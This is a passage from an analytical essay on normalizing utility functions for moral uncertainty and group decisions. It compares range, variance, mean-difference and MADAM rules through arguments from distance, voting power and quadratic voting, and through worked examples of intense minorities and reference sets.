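The familiarity of Euclidean distance in physical space is no reason to expect it in a space of utility functions. *Moral Uncertainty* uses it without discussing alternatives, and concludes that variance normalization is the only way to provide equal say in this sense. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are more cautious, accepting that Euclidean distance isn't obviously correct. They don't think this argument alone establishes variance normalization. Euclidean distance, or l², belongs to an infinite family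 of similar distances with l¹ and l∞ at its ends. It is the only one in the family that treats all directions alike, so that rotating the space leaves every distance unchanged. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues grant that mathematical taste could lead someone to prefer l¹, l² or l∞.

Suppose there are a hundred options, and one theory scores a single option 1 point above the rest. Another theory scores four options above the rest, all by the same amount. For the two theories to be equally far from indifference, that amount must be 0.25 under l¹, about 0.51 under l² and 1 under l∞. The choice of distance therefore determines how strong a preference for several options must be to count as much as a given preference for one.

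The Euclidean rate treats all directions alike, which would be a good reason to adopt it if rotations meant something for preferences. Renaming the options clearly shouldn't affect anyone's influence, and it doesn't under any of the three distances. But a rotation replaces the utilities of separate options with mixtures of them, and it is hard to see why that should leave influence unchanged.

Taken literally, the idea of credit favours l¹. If it takes one credit to move one option by one point, it should take two to move two options by one point each. Under Euclidean distance, it takes only √2, or about 1.41. MADAM is then the rule that gives every theory the same credit. To get variance, we would have to count the square of each move, so that moving one option by 2 points uses as much credit as moving four options by 1 point each. There might be a good argument for squaring the moves, but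 it doesn't follow from the idea of equal credit.

Even if we leave the choice of distance open, the argument rules out maximum minus mean and mean minus minimum. The distances in question are the same in opposite directions, so reversing all of Ana's preferences leaves her equally far from the line, which is the mirror-image test in geometric form.

MD can also be a distance from indifference, although it isn't in the l¹-to-l∞ family. Suppose we define the length of a utility function as its MD plus the absolute value of its mean. This meets the usual mathematical conditions for a length. The nearest indifferent point again has c = μ, and the distance to it is MD. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask for a "natural notion of distance", and this one looks contrived, but nothing else in the argument excludes it.

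### Other geometries of utility space

A theorem from voting theory gives some independent support for Euclidean geometry. In *Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015), Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues wanted a neutral way to generate random voters with utilities rather than just rankings. To draw voters uniformly, they needed a measure of distance between two voters' preferences.

They treat all the utility functions that represent the same preferences as a single point, and show two ways of drawing the resulting space for three candidates. Range normalization, which makes every voter's utilities run from −1 to 1, places the voters along six edges of a cube. Variance normalization, which gives every voter's utilities a mean of 0 and squares that add up to 1, places them on a circle. The distances between voters depend on which drawing we use.

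Durand and colleagues then impose two conditions. First, renaming the candidates must not change any distance. Second, suppose Betty gradually persuades Alice to adopt her preferences, and Alice's preferences change by the shortest route. If the two agreed about a pair of gambles at the start, they must keep agreeing about it throughout. With four or more candidates, the only distance that meets both conditions, apart from a change of unit, is the one measured along the surface of a sphere. With three candidates, the cube also qualifies.

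The theorem supports variance normalization less than it may seem to. It covers only Riemannian metrics, which behave like Euclidean distance at small scales, so it doesn't compare l² with l¹ or l∞. It also concerns the distance between two people's preferences, which amounts to an angle, about 125 degrees for Ana and Ben whatever units we use. Complete indifference has to be left out of the space because no distance can accommodate it, so there is no distance from indifference to equalize. Durand and colleagues themselves warn against using the sphere to compare people. If a change of candidate moves one voter up by 0.71 and another down by 0.35, it doesn't follow that the first gains more than the second loses.

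Leicht (2023) instead ties equal say to a fixed total, in effect applying the unit-sum convention to moral theories. But a theory that gives every option the same score has no influence, even though its scores add up to the full total. Adding a constant to every score also changes the sum, so the rule needs a fixed zero point. If that point is each theory's worst option, the rule reduces to Sen's, which fails the mirror-image test.

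### Distance without influence

Even if we could agree on a distance, it might not measure influence. Suppose Cleo joins Ana and Ben. She wants to avoid S and is indifferent among P, Q and R, so her utilities are 1, 1, 1 and 0. She is exactly as far from indifference as Ana under l¹, l² and l∞. But S was already in last place, and Cleo adds the same amount to each of the other options, so she can't affect the choice.

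A defender of the argument can reply that equal say applies before anyone knows what the others want. At that point S might have been a serious contender, and Cleo's opposition might have decided the outcome. This reply is sensible, but it relies on the chance of changing a decision, which is not part of the definition of distance. The second formal argument for variance normalization, based on voting power, starts from that chance.

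## Equal say as voting power

In voting theory, a person's *voting power* is the probability that their vote decides the outcome, assuming that every way the others might vote is equally likely.

When three people vote between two candidates, any two of them can vote in four ways. In two of these they split, so the third voter decides the outcome. Each voter therefore has a voting power of 1/2. With five voters, any four of them split evenly in 6 of 16 cases, so each voter's power is 3/8. Voting power needn't be proportional to the number of votes someone has. If three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats in a parliament of 100, each decides the outcome exactly when the other two disagree, so the party with 2 seats has as much power as the others. A party with 51 or more seats has all the power.

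### From votes to credences

Voters have one vote each, while moral theories can have any credence. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues deal with this by imagining larger and larger electorates. If all credences were multiples of 10%, there could be ten voters, with each theory getting one for every 10% of credence. Multiples of 1% would take a hundred voters. In the limit, each voter stands for a tiny amount of credence, and they ask how much power the first tiny amount of credence in each theory has. They look at the first amount to avoid the problem of the party with 51 seats, since a theory with a credence of 95% may already settle every decision, so that a little more credence makes no difference.

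Suppose, then, that each option x already has a score G(x) from everything else the decision-maker believes, and we don't know what these scores are. We add a theory T with a small credence ε and shrink everything else to make room, so that the new total is

εT(x) + (1 − ε)G(x).

The same set-up works for people if we read G as the total of everyone else's utilities and give the newcomer a tiny weight.

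### How a small addition changes the decision

Take two options, with B ahead of A before the addition and T scoring A above B. A overtakes B if

ε(T(A) − T(B)) > (1 − ε)(G(B) − G(A)).

Since ε is tiny, this happens only if B's lead is smaller than about ε times the gap between A and B on T's scale. For example, suppose the difference between the two existing scores is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, and we add 1% credence in a theory that puts A 3 points above B. A overtakes B if B's lead is between 0 and about 0.03, which has a probability of 0.03/20, or 0.15%. If the theory put A 6 points above B, it could overcome leads twice as large, and the probability would double to 0.3%. In general, the probability of a flip is about

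ε · f · |T(A) − T(B)|,

where f, the probability density of the existing difference at zero, measures how often the two options are nearly tied.

When there are more than two options, a flip changes the decision only if it happens at the top of the ranking. We can ignore near-ties among three or more leading options, because their probability shrinks with ε² rather than ε. If we also have no idea which options the existing scores favour, every pair is equally likely to be in a close race for first place, so f is the same for all pairs. Adding up the pairs, weighted by how often they occur, gives a total probability proportional to

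Σ p(x)p(y)|T(x) − T(y)|,

which is the theory's MD. Two theories therefore have the same chance of being decisive if and only if they have the same MD.

The published proof multiplies the probability that B is in the lead by the probability that A and B are nearly tied, as if these were independent. They generally aren't, but the conclusion still holds because the correct probability is also the same for every pair.

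So far, every changed decision counts equally. But according to utilitarianism, it matters far more to get the right decision about whether a million people die than about whether to prick someone with a pin. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore multiply the probability of each flip by the improvement it brings according to T. This improvement is again the gap between A and B, so the expected gain from a pair is about

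ε · f · (T(A) − T(B))².

The average squared gap between two independently drawn options is twice the variance. The gap between their scores equals the gap between the scores' deviations from the mean. When this is squared, the two squared deviations average σ² each, and the cross term averages zero. Two theories therefore have the same expected gain if and only if they have the same variance.

Unlike the argument from distance, this gives a reason for the squaring in variance normalization. The gap enters once through the chance of changing the decision and again through the value of changing it.

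### Measuring the gain in the units being chosen

An expected gain needs a unit, and a normalization is supposed to supply it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require that we measure each theory's gain in the same units we use to make the decision. They call a normalization that equalizes expected gains in these units self-consistently fair.

On Ana and Ben's original scales, every gap is either 0 or 1, and the MD is 0.375 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. A tiny weight on Ana's preferences is therefore three quarters as likely to change the decision as the same weight on Ben's, and its expected gain is also three quarters as large. Multiplying Ana's utilities by 4/3 would equalize the chances, but it would make her expected gain larger than Ben's. Doubling her scale, for example, would double both her chance of changing the decision and the recorded size of each of her gains, so her expected gain would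 quadruple. To raise her expected gain by a factor of only 4/3, we multiply her utilities by the square root of 4/3, about 1.15, which is what variance normalization does.

Equal gains could lead to almost any rule if gains didn't have to be measured on the same scale used to make decisions. Suppose we make decisions with utilities divided by s but measure gains with utilities divided by some other quantity r. The expected gain is then proportional to σ²/(s·r). If r is the range, equal gains require s to be proportional to the variance divided by the range, and other choices of r give other rules. If r equals s, the expected gain is proportional to σ²/s², which is the same for everyone only if s is proportional to the standard deviation.

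This constraint is strong if true comparisons between theories exist, although the paper remarks that it doesn't sound strong. Suppose two theories have the same pattern of scores, but the stakes are truly twice as high on the second. Equalizing their gains in true units would give the second theory half the spread of the first, so that it changed half as many decisions and gained twice as much from each. A theory would lose influence because more was at stake. Measuring gains in normalized units avoids this absurd result by ignoring the true comparison.

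### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the probability of a near-tie varies smoothly and isn't zero. If the existing scores were certain to be exactly equal, any addition, however small, would settle the decision, so the size of the gaps wouldn't matter. The proof also requires a technical condition that keeps the averages finite when there are infinitely many possible decisions.

Two other assumptions matter more. One is that we don't know which options the existing scores favour, so swapping the options' names must leave all the probabilities unchanged, as in the standard definition of voting power.

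The other assumption is that the chance of an option appearing in a decision doesn't depend on which other options appear, so the formulas can treat x and y as independent draws. Real options tend to come in groups, though. Suppose a theory scores every choice of career at 100 and every choice of dinner at 0. Its variance over all options is large, but it can't affect either decision, because it scores all careers equally and all dinners equally. Independence rules this case out by treating careers and dinners as alternatives to each other. Without that assumption, a theory's influence depends on the gaps between its scores for options that can appear in the same decision.

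### When we can predict the majority

The ignorance assumption also fails in many ordinary cases. Suppose a town must decide whether to put a bus stop on the north or south side of a square, and whether to keep the swimming pool open in winter. This gives four combinations, each with a weight of one quarter. Nora cares only about having the bus stop on the north side, and Omar cares only about keeping the pool open. Each gives a utility of 1 to the two combinations they like and 0 to the other two. Both have a standard deviation of 0.5, and all six measures of spread treat them alike.

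Everyone else's total on the bus stop could favour either side by up to 10 points, with every margin equally likely. Nora's 1 point changes the outcome if the others favour the south side by less than 1, which has a probability of 1/20. Most people want to close the pool, and the margin there is equally likely to be anything from 10 points for opening it to 90 points against. Omar's chance of changing the outcome is only 1/100.

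We would have to multiply Omar's utilities by 5 to give him the same chance as Nora. Multiplying them by √5, or about 2.24, would give him the same expected gain, measured on his new scale. He would then have a 2.24% chance of gaining 2.24 points, which is the same expected gain as Nora's 5% chance of gaining 1 point.

The rule could include such corrections by giving more weight to pairs of options that are likely to be in close contention. But this would require a forecast of everyone's preferences, and the forecast would have to change as the corrections changed the totals. It would also give Omar extra weight just because few people agree with him. Hardly anyone thinks that a voter in a safe constituency should get five votes to make up for the small chance of swinging the result. That seems a good reason to assume ignorance of people's preferences, even when we know something about them.

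The drawback is that equal say no longer means equal influence on the decisions people actually face. Under moral uncertainty the two can differ greatly, because a decision-maker usually has some idea of her own credences. If she has 90% credence in one theory and 5% in another that nearly always opposes it, the second will rarely change what she does, even after variance normalization. It has an equal say only in terms of what it could have changed if she had started out with no idea what to believe.

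### Equal chances or equal gains?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to count gains because theories come with a measure of how much better one option is than another, and we already take the expectation of this measure when we are unsure about ordinary facts. Election analysts leave it out only because ballots don't usually record how strongly voters feel. *Moral Uncertainty* presents only the version with gains and doesn't mention that counting chances leads to MD. It treats the argument as more compelling than the one from distance.

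The ten-option theories from the earlier comparison illustrate the difference between the two standards. After variance normalization, the bipolar theory has a range of 2 and the top-heavy theory a range of 3.33. The top-heavy theory has only 60% of the bipolar theory's chance of changing a decision, since it is indifferent between most pairs of options. But each change is worth 3.33 to it instead of 2, so the two theories have equal expected gains (0.6 × 3.33 = 2). If we equalized chances instead, the top-heavy theory's expected gain would be about 2.8 times the bipolar theory's.

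Counting gains seems right to me for moral theories to the extent that expected choiceworthiness is the right standard. It would be odd to weigh options by how much is at stake and then judge influence by a method that gives a pinprick the same weight as a million deaths.

For people the case is weaker, because an equal chance of deciding has an appeal of its own. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) describe one person, one vote as fair in this sense. They object that it doesn't give proportional weight to people with stronger interests, so a majority that cares little can override a minority that cares a lot. This is a good objection to ballots that record only a first choice, but it doesn't apply to MD, because under MD, as under variance normalization, people still add more to the total where their preferences are stronger. The two rules differ only in how they set each person's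 overall scale, and someone who thinks of fairness as equal control could reasonably choose MD.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also point out that variance normalization is the only rule supported by both the argument from distance and the argument from voting power. The argument from distance adds little support, because it leads to variance only if we choose Euclidean distance, so the case for variance normalization rests mostly on voting power.

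### Does variance normalization reward honesty?

The same calculation explains why people often say that variance normalization rewards honest reporting when everyone has the same beliefs about how likely the outcomes are. If someone reports utilities v but their true utilities are u, the chance of each flip depends on the gap in v, and its value to them depends on the gap in u. Their expected gain is proportional to the covariance of v and u. Since the rule fixes the variance of v, the best report is the one most closely correlated with u, which is u itself. This is why the honest ballot beat the exaggerated one in Merrill's example.

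The result depends on the voter expecting every pair of options to be equally likely to be in close contention. Suppose Petra cares equally about the bus stop and the pool, but the vote on the bus stop is five times as likely to be close. Her best report exaggerates the bus stop's importance to five times the pool's, which raises her expected gain by about 20%. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, reports that the voting theorist Jameson Quinn raised a similar objection. Quinn argued that real voters are far from sharing beliefs about election outcomes, and that quadratic voting encourages a particularly bad kind of strategic voting. (In quadratic voting, casting v votes on an issue costs v² credits, so a fixed budget limits the sum of the squared votes, much as variance normalization does.) Demski didn't fully follow the reasoning but came away thinking that range normalization was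 probably better in practice, since strategic voters would give every candidate the top or bottom score, which is a fairly good way to vote.

One likely reason for the difference is that under range normalization, a voter can give a top score to a candidate with no chance of winning without reducing her effect on the other races. When the sum of squares is fixed, supporting that candidate leaves less for the others. Voters then have a reason to abandon anyone they expect to lose, and a candidate most people like can lose because everyone expects her to. Smith (2000) also favours range voting for large electorates, arguing that it gives voters an incentive and an opportunity to give more information about more candidates.

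Honesty among voters may not be a good basis for choosing between the rules. Núñez and Pivato show in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations* that for any deterministic voting rule, there is a random rule that gives every voter a reason to be honest and, in a large enough population, almost always picks the same winner. A large electorate that accepts a small element of chance could therefore have honest ballots under either normalization.

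## Concentrated and diffuse stakes

*The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) introduces a long-standing difficulty for majority rule with an example. Two couples having coffee after dinner must decide whether to play bridge, go to the movies, listen to music or sit and chat. Three of the four have mild preferences, but Mr. Smith is tired and has a strong one. The political scientist Robert Dahl had argued in 1956 that a minority that cares intensely should be able to prevail over an indifferent majority, but that no practical rule could ensure this, partly because nobody can observe how strongly people feel.

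A normalization doesn't help Mr. Smith if its reference set contains only these four ways to spend the evening, because everyone's utilities then get the same spread, however mild or strong their preferences. It can help him if the reference set covers many evenings and he is usually easy-going, because tonight's choice then accounts for a large share of his total spread. Under these rules, a person's influence on a choice depends on how their stakes are distributed across choices.

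A person's stakes can be concentrated on only a few of the issues a group has to decide, or on something that happens under very few of the options. Range normalization gives more weight than the other rules to people with the first kind of concentrated stakes, and less weight to people with the second kind.

### One issue among a hundred

Suppose a town must settle 100 independent yes/no issues, each equally likely to go either way. An option is a complete list of 100 decisions. Ines cares only about keeping the library open. Her opponents want to close it, but each of them cares equally about all 100 issues. How many of them would it take to offset her preference?

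If Ines has a utility of 1 when the library stays open and 0 when it closes, and each opponent gets 1 point for every issue that goes their way, the library is worth 1 to everyone before normalization. Afterwards, its value to Ines is 1 divided by her spread, and its value to each opponent is 1 divided by that opponent's spread. The number of opponents she balances is therefore an opponent's spread divided by her own.

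| Rule | Ines's spread | An opponent's spread | Opponents she balances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| MD | 0.5 | 5.63 | 11.3 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| MADAM | 0.5 | 3.98 | 8.0 |

The opponents' figures are the same as those for the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. The variance of one toss is 1/4, and the variances of independent tosses add up, so the total variance is 25 and the standard deviation is 5. MADAM is the average distance of the count from 50, and MD is the average gap between the counts in two separate runs of 100 tosses.

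An opponent's range is 100 because an opponent could lose every issue or win every issue. But each of these extremes has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. Wins on some issues usually offset losses on others, so about 96% of the options give an opponent between 40 and 60 points. Range normalization shrinks the opponents' utilities as if they typically varied across the whole range from 0 to 100.

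The difference between the rules grows with the number of issues. With n issues, Ines balances n opponents under range normalization and √n under variance normalization. For large n, she balances about 1.13√n under MD and 0.80√n under MADAM. With 10,000 issues, she would balance 10,000 opponents under range normalization but 100 under variance normalization.

### A budget of squared weights

Let w be the weight a person puts on an issue, meaning the gap in utility between winning and losing it. When the issues are independent and evenly balanced, the variance of the person's utilities is

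σ² = (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)/4.

Giving everyone the same variance therefore gives everyone the same total of squared weights. If that total is 100, Ines can put a weight of 10 on the library, while an opponent can put a weight of 1 on each of the 100 issues. Someone who cares equally about four issues gets a weight of 5 on each, since 4 × 25 = 100.

Under range normalization, a weight of w uses up w of the budget instead of w², because the range is the sum of the weights. The same three people would get weights of 100, 1 and 25. Under MD and MADAM, the amount a given weight uses up isn't fixed, because its effect on the total depends on the other weights. But with many issues of similar importance, both are close to a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so they work much like a squared budget.

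Variance normalization fixes the sum of each person's squared weights, so a like-minded group has more influence when its members all care about the same many issues than when each cares about a different one. If 100 people agree about everything and each cares equally about all 100 issues, their combined weight on every issue is 100. If each cared about a different issue instead, their combined weight on every issue would be 10. Under range normalization, it would be 100 in both cases.

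Quadratic voting prices votes the same way, so v votes on an issue cost v² credits. Lalley and Weyl (2018) explain the choice of the square in *Quadratic Voting*. Suppose winning is worth u credits to a voter, and each extra vote has the same small chance q of changing the result. An extra vote is then worth q·u and costs about 2v, so the voter keeps buying until 2v = q·u, which makes the number of votes proportional to u.

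No other pricing rule gives this result for all possible values. Suppose one voter cares four times as much as another. If v votes cost v², she buys four times as many votes as the other voter. If they cost v¹·⁵, she buys sixteen times as many, and if they cost v³, only twice as many. As the exponent falls toward 1, the voter with the strongest preference comes to decide the outcome alone. As it rises without limit, the number of votes each person buys approaches one, which is ordinary majority voting.

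If voters have equal budgets to spread over many issues, their best votes can be written down exactly. In an appendix, Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, assume that every additional vote is equally likely to matter, on any issue, and set each budget to 1. A voter with values u₁, …, uₙ then casts

vⱼ = uⱼ/√(u₁² + … + uₙ²)

votes on issue j. For independent, evenly balanced issues, the divisor is twice the standard deviation of the voter's utilities. So these votes are the variance-normalized utilities, apart from a factor of 2 that is the same for everyone.

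This also means that a voter who cares ten times as much about every issue casts the same votes. Casella and Sanchez note that quadratic voting picks the side with the higher total value if the divisors are similar across voters, or if we also divide by them when measuring welfare. Lalley and Weyl measure everyone's values in credits and assume that society considers the distribution of credits fair. Both approaches assume a way of comparing people, which quadratic voting then applies.

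Quadratic voting no longer matches variance normalization when issues are unevenly balanced or correlated. If one outcome of an issue has probability p, the issue contributes w²·p(1 − p) to the variance, whereas quadratic voting charges w² regardless of p. If two issues always go the same way, variance normalization treats them as a single issue with double the weight, which uses twice as much of the budget as two independent issues would, while quadratic voting charges for them separately.

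### One route in ten thousand

Planners are considering 10,000 equally weighted routes for a railway. One would require them to demolish Yusuf's house, and he is indifferent among the others. Half the routes have a station on the east side of town and half on the west. Yusuf's opponents care only about the station's location, and they want it in the east. Suppose the choice comes down to the route through Yusuf's house, which has an eastern station, and one western route.

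Yusuf and his opponents each care about only one event, so each has only two levels of utility, as Ana and Ben did. The same formulas give their spreads, with the event's probability p (up to one half) replacing the share of options at the top level. A person's normalized stake is the utility gap of 1 divided by their spread.

| Rule | Normalized stake | p = 1/2 | p = 1/10,000 | Opponents Yusuf balances |
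| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| MD | 1/(2p(1 − p)) | 2 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| MADAM | 1/p | 2 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Range normalization, which was the best rule for Ines, is the worst for Yusuf. The reason is the same in both cases: the range counts extreme outcomes in full, however rare they are. In the library case, the rare extremes are the opponents' total victory and total defeat, so the opponents' utilities shrink. In the railway case, the rare extreme is the loss of Yusuf's house, so his utilities get no boost from its rarity. (His utilities resemble those of a top-heavy theory, and his opponents' those of a bipolar theory.)

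MADAM's rank also reverses, from giving Ines the least protection of the four rules to giving Yusuf the most. Variance normalization is less extreme in both cases, but a ratio of 50 to 1 is still large, and it depends on the number of routes. If the planners had considered only 100 routes, Yusuf would balance about 5 opponents instead of 50. Before relying on such a figure, we would need to know where the probabilities come from.

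This protection reduces Yusuf's influence over anything else he cares about. Suppose he also wants a western station, and on his own scale his house matters 100 times as much. The station contributes 1/4 to his variance and the house about 1, so his standard deviation is about 1.12. After normalization, his stake in the station is about 0.9, compared with 2 for someone who cares only about the station. He therefore has less than half that person's influence over the station, because of an event that will almost certainly never happen.

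### Faint preferences

Vera also wants to avoid just one of the 10,000 routes, but she barely minds it and objects only because it would spoil the symmetry of the railway map. Her preferences have the same pattern as Yusuf's, so each rule gives her the same stake as him.

People with no real interest in a decision can also lend their influence to others. Suppose Ines's brother has no opinion on any of the town's 100 issues, except that he would be slightly pleased if she got her way on the library. Variance normalization gives him a weight of 10 on that issue, the same as hers, so together they balance 20 opponents.

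Faint preferences are also hard to measure. Suppose most people's true utilities have a standard deviation of 1 on some common scale, and the survey that records them adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors then make up about 1% of the recorded variance. For someone whose true utilities have a standard deviation of only 0.01, the errors make up about 99%. Variance normalization gives that person's recorded utilities the same variance as everyone else's, so what they contribute to the total is almost entirely measurement error.

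We could fix this by no longer scaling people up once their spread falls below a minimum, but a minimum that applies to everyone requires a unit we can already compare between people. If we had one, we might not need a normalization. Only complete indifference can be made an exception without such a unit, because the spread is zero and the scale makes no difference. So as a person's interest fades, their influence stays at full strength until they are exactly indifferent, when it drops to zero.

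Someone who sees normalization as a fair way of counting might accept this, since a person who barely cares about an election still has a full vote. But many such people stay at home. Casella and Sanchez mention research showing that people with weaker preferences abstain when voting is optional and takes some effort. Abstention filters out weak preferences imperfectly, because voting may take more effort for people on one side than on the other, but a rule that scales everyone to the same spread doesn't filter them out at all.

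### Strong preferences and infinite variance

The same scaling works against people for whom everything matters more. Lena has a painful illness, and the temperature, noise and seating in her office matter ten times as much to her as to her colleagues. If her utilities are exactly ten times a colleague's, each of these rules divides them by a number ten times as large and gives both people the same influence. She would get extra weight on the temperature only if she cared less about the noise and the seating.

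This scaling down is the intended result for the utility monster, an imagined person whose preferences are strong enough to dominate any sum. But a rule that does not compare strength of preference between people must treat Lena the same way.

A stranger problem is that a person's variance can be infinite if their utilities have no upper limit. Suppose Tomás has an endless list of options with utilities of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Their weights are 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, each a quarter of the one before. His mean utility is finite, since 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 3. But every option adds 3 to his mean squared utility (3/4 × 2² = 3, 3/16 × 4² = 3 and so on), so his variance is infinite.

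Dividing Tomás's utilities by their infinite standard deviation reduces the gap between any two of his options to zero, so he has no influence on any choice between them. His MADAM is 1 and his MD about 1.7, so either of those rules would give him some influence. *Moral Uncertainty* counts it in favour of variance normalization that it can handle many unbounded theories, which range normalization can't. But it can do so only if extreme values become rare quickly enough compared with how fast they grow, and Tomás's don't. If the weights only halved each time his utility doubled, even his mean would be infinite, and MD and MADAM would fail as well.

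Requiring utilities to have a limit would rule out infinite variance, but it wouldn't solve the underlying problem. If we cut off Tomás's list after 100 options, his standard deviation is about 17, and the gap between his two most common options counts for 0.12. If we cut it off after 10,000, the gap counts for about 0.012. The options that cause this decline are so rare that he could never expect to face them.

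### Should an intense minority win?

Lalley and Weyl argue that letting intense minorities win can benefit both sides. If some people would give up influence over the swimming pool for more influence over the library, and others would do the opposite, a one-person-one-vote rule prevents a trade that would benefit them all. Posner and Weyl add that the usual protections for minorities, such as supermajority rules and rights protected by courts, work badly and can cause gridlock or corruption.

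Brighouse and Fleurbaey go further in *Democracy and Proportionality*, arguing that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. On this view, equal votes are right only when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a general election. When stakes are very unequal, they argue, equal power shows less respect for people because it leaves those with much to lose at the mercy of those who are barely affected. They also point out that we already accept this reasoning when we let a town decide its local affairs without asking the rest of the country.

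They support the principle with a theorem. It uses a measure of how well each option serves each person's interests, if necessary with extra weight for gains to the worse off. In a vote between two options, each person gets a number of votes equal to the difference between the options for them on this measure. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the option with the higher total across people wins, because the margin of victory is the difference between the two totals. The difficult part is deciding how many votes each person gets, which requires comparing people's interests.

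By stakes, Brighouse and Fleurbaey mean effects on a person's flourishing, and in typical cases they don't think that feeling strongly about an issue is enough to justify giving someone more power. They could therefore give extra weight to Yusuf, who may lose his house, and to Lena, but not to Vera. A statistical normalization gives extra weight to Yusuf and Vera, but not to Lena. It favors people who have few concerns or who are concerned about rare events, and these traits don't reliably show that a person has a lot to lose. An advantage of normalization is that nobody needs the authority to judge which interests are serious, whereas Brighouse and Fleurbaey's approach requires someone to do so.

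Aggregation can also give concentrated interests too much weight. The 50 people whom Yusuf balances might each lose twenty minutes a day for decades. Small losses spread over many people are easy to overlook, which helps industries that lobby for subsidies. Under range normalization, a supporter who cared only about a subsidy would balance 100 taxpayers who each cared equally about 100 issues. Variance normalization reduces this number to 10, which seems a strong reason to prefer it when some people care about more issues than others.

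Casella and Sanchez used four propositions drafted for the 2016 California ballot to test how often intense minorities would win and whether their victories would be worthwhile. Each respondent first divided 100 points among the propositions according to importance. In the quadratic voting group, 313 people then chose among one ordinary vote on every proposition, three votes worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each, or a single vote worth 2. Each option roughly follows a squared budget, since the squares of its votes add up to between 4 and 4.5.

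Casella and Sanchez then simulated 10,000 electorates by drawing people at random from this group, using several assumptions about how they would vote. On average, a minority won on at least one proposition in about 30% of the simulations. Quadratic voting achieved 98% of the possible improvement over random decisions, compared with 94% for majority voting, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In 31% of the simulations with a minority victory, total welfare was lower than under majority voting.

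Many of these losses probably came from how people used their votes. Forty percent of respondents chose the single heavy vote, but only 24% would have done so if they had followed the theory. When Casella and Sanchez added a second group of respondents and simulated voters who followed the theory, only about 3% of the simulations with a minority victory had a welfare loss.

Whether one side's victory counts as a welfare loss also depends on how utilities are scaled. Casella and Sanchez measured welfare by adding up the points. Giving everyone 100 points to divide among independent propositions amounts to range normalization, although quadratic voting is closer to variance normalization. Suppose one person gives a proposition all 100 points and three opponents give it 25 each. The supporter should win by 100 to 75 if the points are added up. Under variance normalization, the supporter has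 twice the weight of each opponent, so the opponents should win by 3 to 2.

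## Choosing the reference set and its weights

Yusuf, whose house stood in the way of one railway route, counted as much as 50 opponents when the planners considered 10,000 routes, but only as much as about 5 when they considered 100. His preferences were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the reference set.

### Narrow and broad normalization

A *narrow* rule measures spread over the options in the present decision, and measures it again for each new decision. A *broad* rule measures spread across all the decisions a person might face and uses the same scale for all of them. These terms come from Amartya Sen. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends a broad rule that takes the variance within each possible decision and averages these variances, weighted by how likely each decision is to arise.

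Suppose someone has 51% credence in a utilitarian theory and 49% in a Kantian one. She must decide whether to lie or tell the truth, and which of two charities to choose, and the theories recommend different options in both decisions. On the Kantian theory, the gap in value between the options is 10 for lying and 1 for the charities. On the utilitarian theory, it is 1 for lying and 10 for the charities. A narrow rule sets every gap to the same size, so the utilitarian option wins both decisions by 51 to 49. A broad rule that gives the two decisions equal weight leaves the gaps unchanged, because the theories already have the same average variance. The Kantian option then wins on lying by 4.9 to 0.51, and the utilitarian option wins on the charities by 5.1 to 0.49.

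Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard this as the main reason to prefer a broad rule, since some decisions clearly matter more to one theory than to another. *Moral Uncertainty*, which MacAskill and Ord also co-wrote, tentatively favours a narrow rule. It replies that if two theories can't be compared, there is no fact about which has more at stake in a decision, so a narrow rule can't get it wrong. But a narrow rule also discards comparisons within a single theory, such as the Kantian theory's implication that lying matters ten times as much as the choice of charity.

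### A cycle under every narrow rule

Narrow rules can also be inconsistent from one decision to the next. In an appendix, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with three theories, R, S and T, which score three options as follows.

| Option | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow rule rescales every theory to the same gap between them, whichever measure of spread it uses. The rule therefore becomes a majority vote weighted by credence. It chooses B over A because R and T, with a combined credence of 0.7, favour B. It chooses C over B because R and S, also with 0.7, favour C. It chooses A over C because S and T, with 0.6, favour A.

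If all three options are available and have equal weights, the measure of spread makes no difference either. Each theory gives the options the scores 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so the theories' spreads are equal. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, argues that we can add the scores in such cases. We can treat the theories as a single theory combined with ordinary uncertainty about which option has which consequences. The expected scores are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, so C wins. If B then becomes unavailable, a narrow rule switches from C to A. A broad rule based on all three options ranks C above B and B above A whichever are available.

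Cyclic preferences can lose a person money. Someone who had C would pay a little to swap it for A, then for B, then for C again, and would end up with C and less money. *Moral Uncertainty* doubts that people with cyclic preferences can really be exploited this way, and cites the philosopher Arif Ahmed's defence of them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that a very minimal form of backward induction (working out the last choice first) defeats Ahmed's defence.

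In a group, the cycle also gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If the group votes on two options and then on the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the chairperson can get any option chosen by leaving it for last.

### A plan that every theory rejects

Gustafsson found a problem that doesn't involve a cycle. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories and is about to read a paper that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%. If the paper supports theory 1, she will choose between a bold option, which scores 5 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2, and a safe option, which scores 4 on both. If it supports theory 2, she will face the same choice with the bold option's scores swapped.

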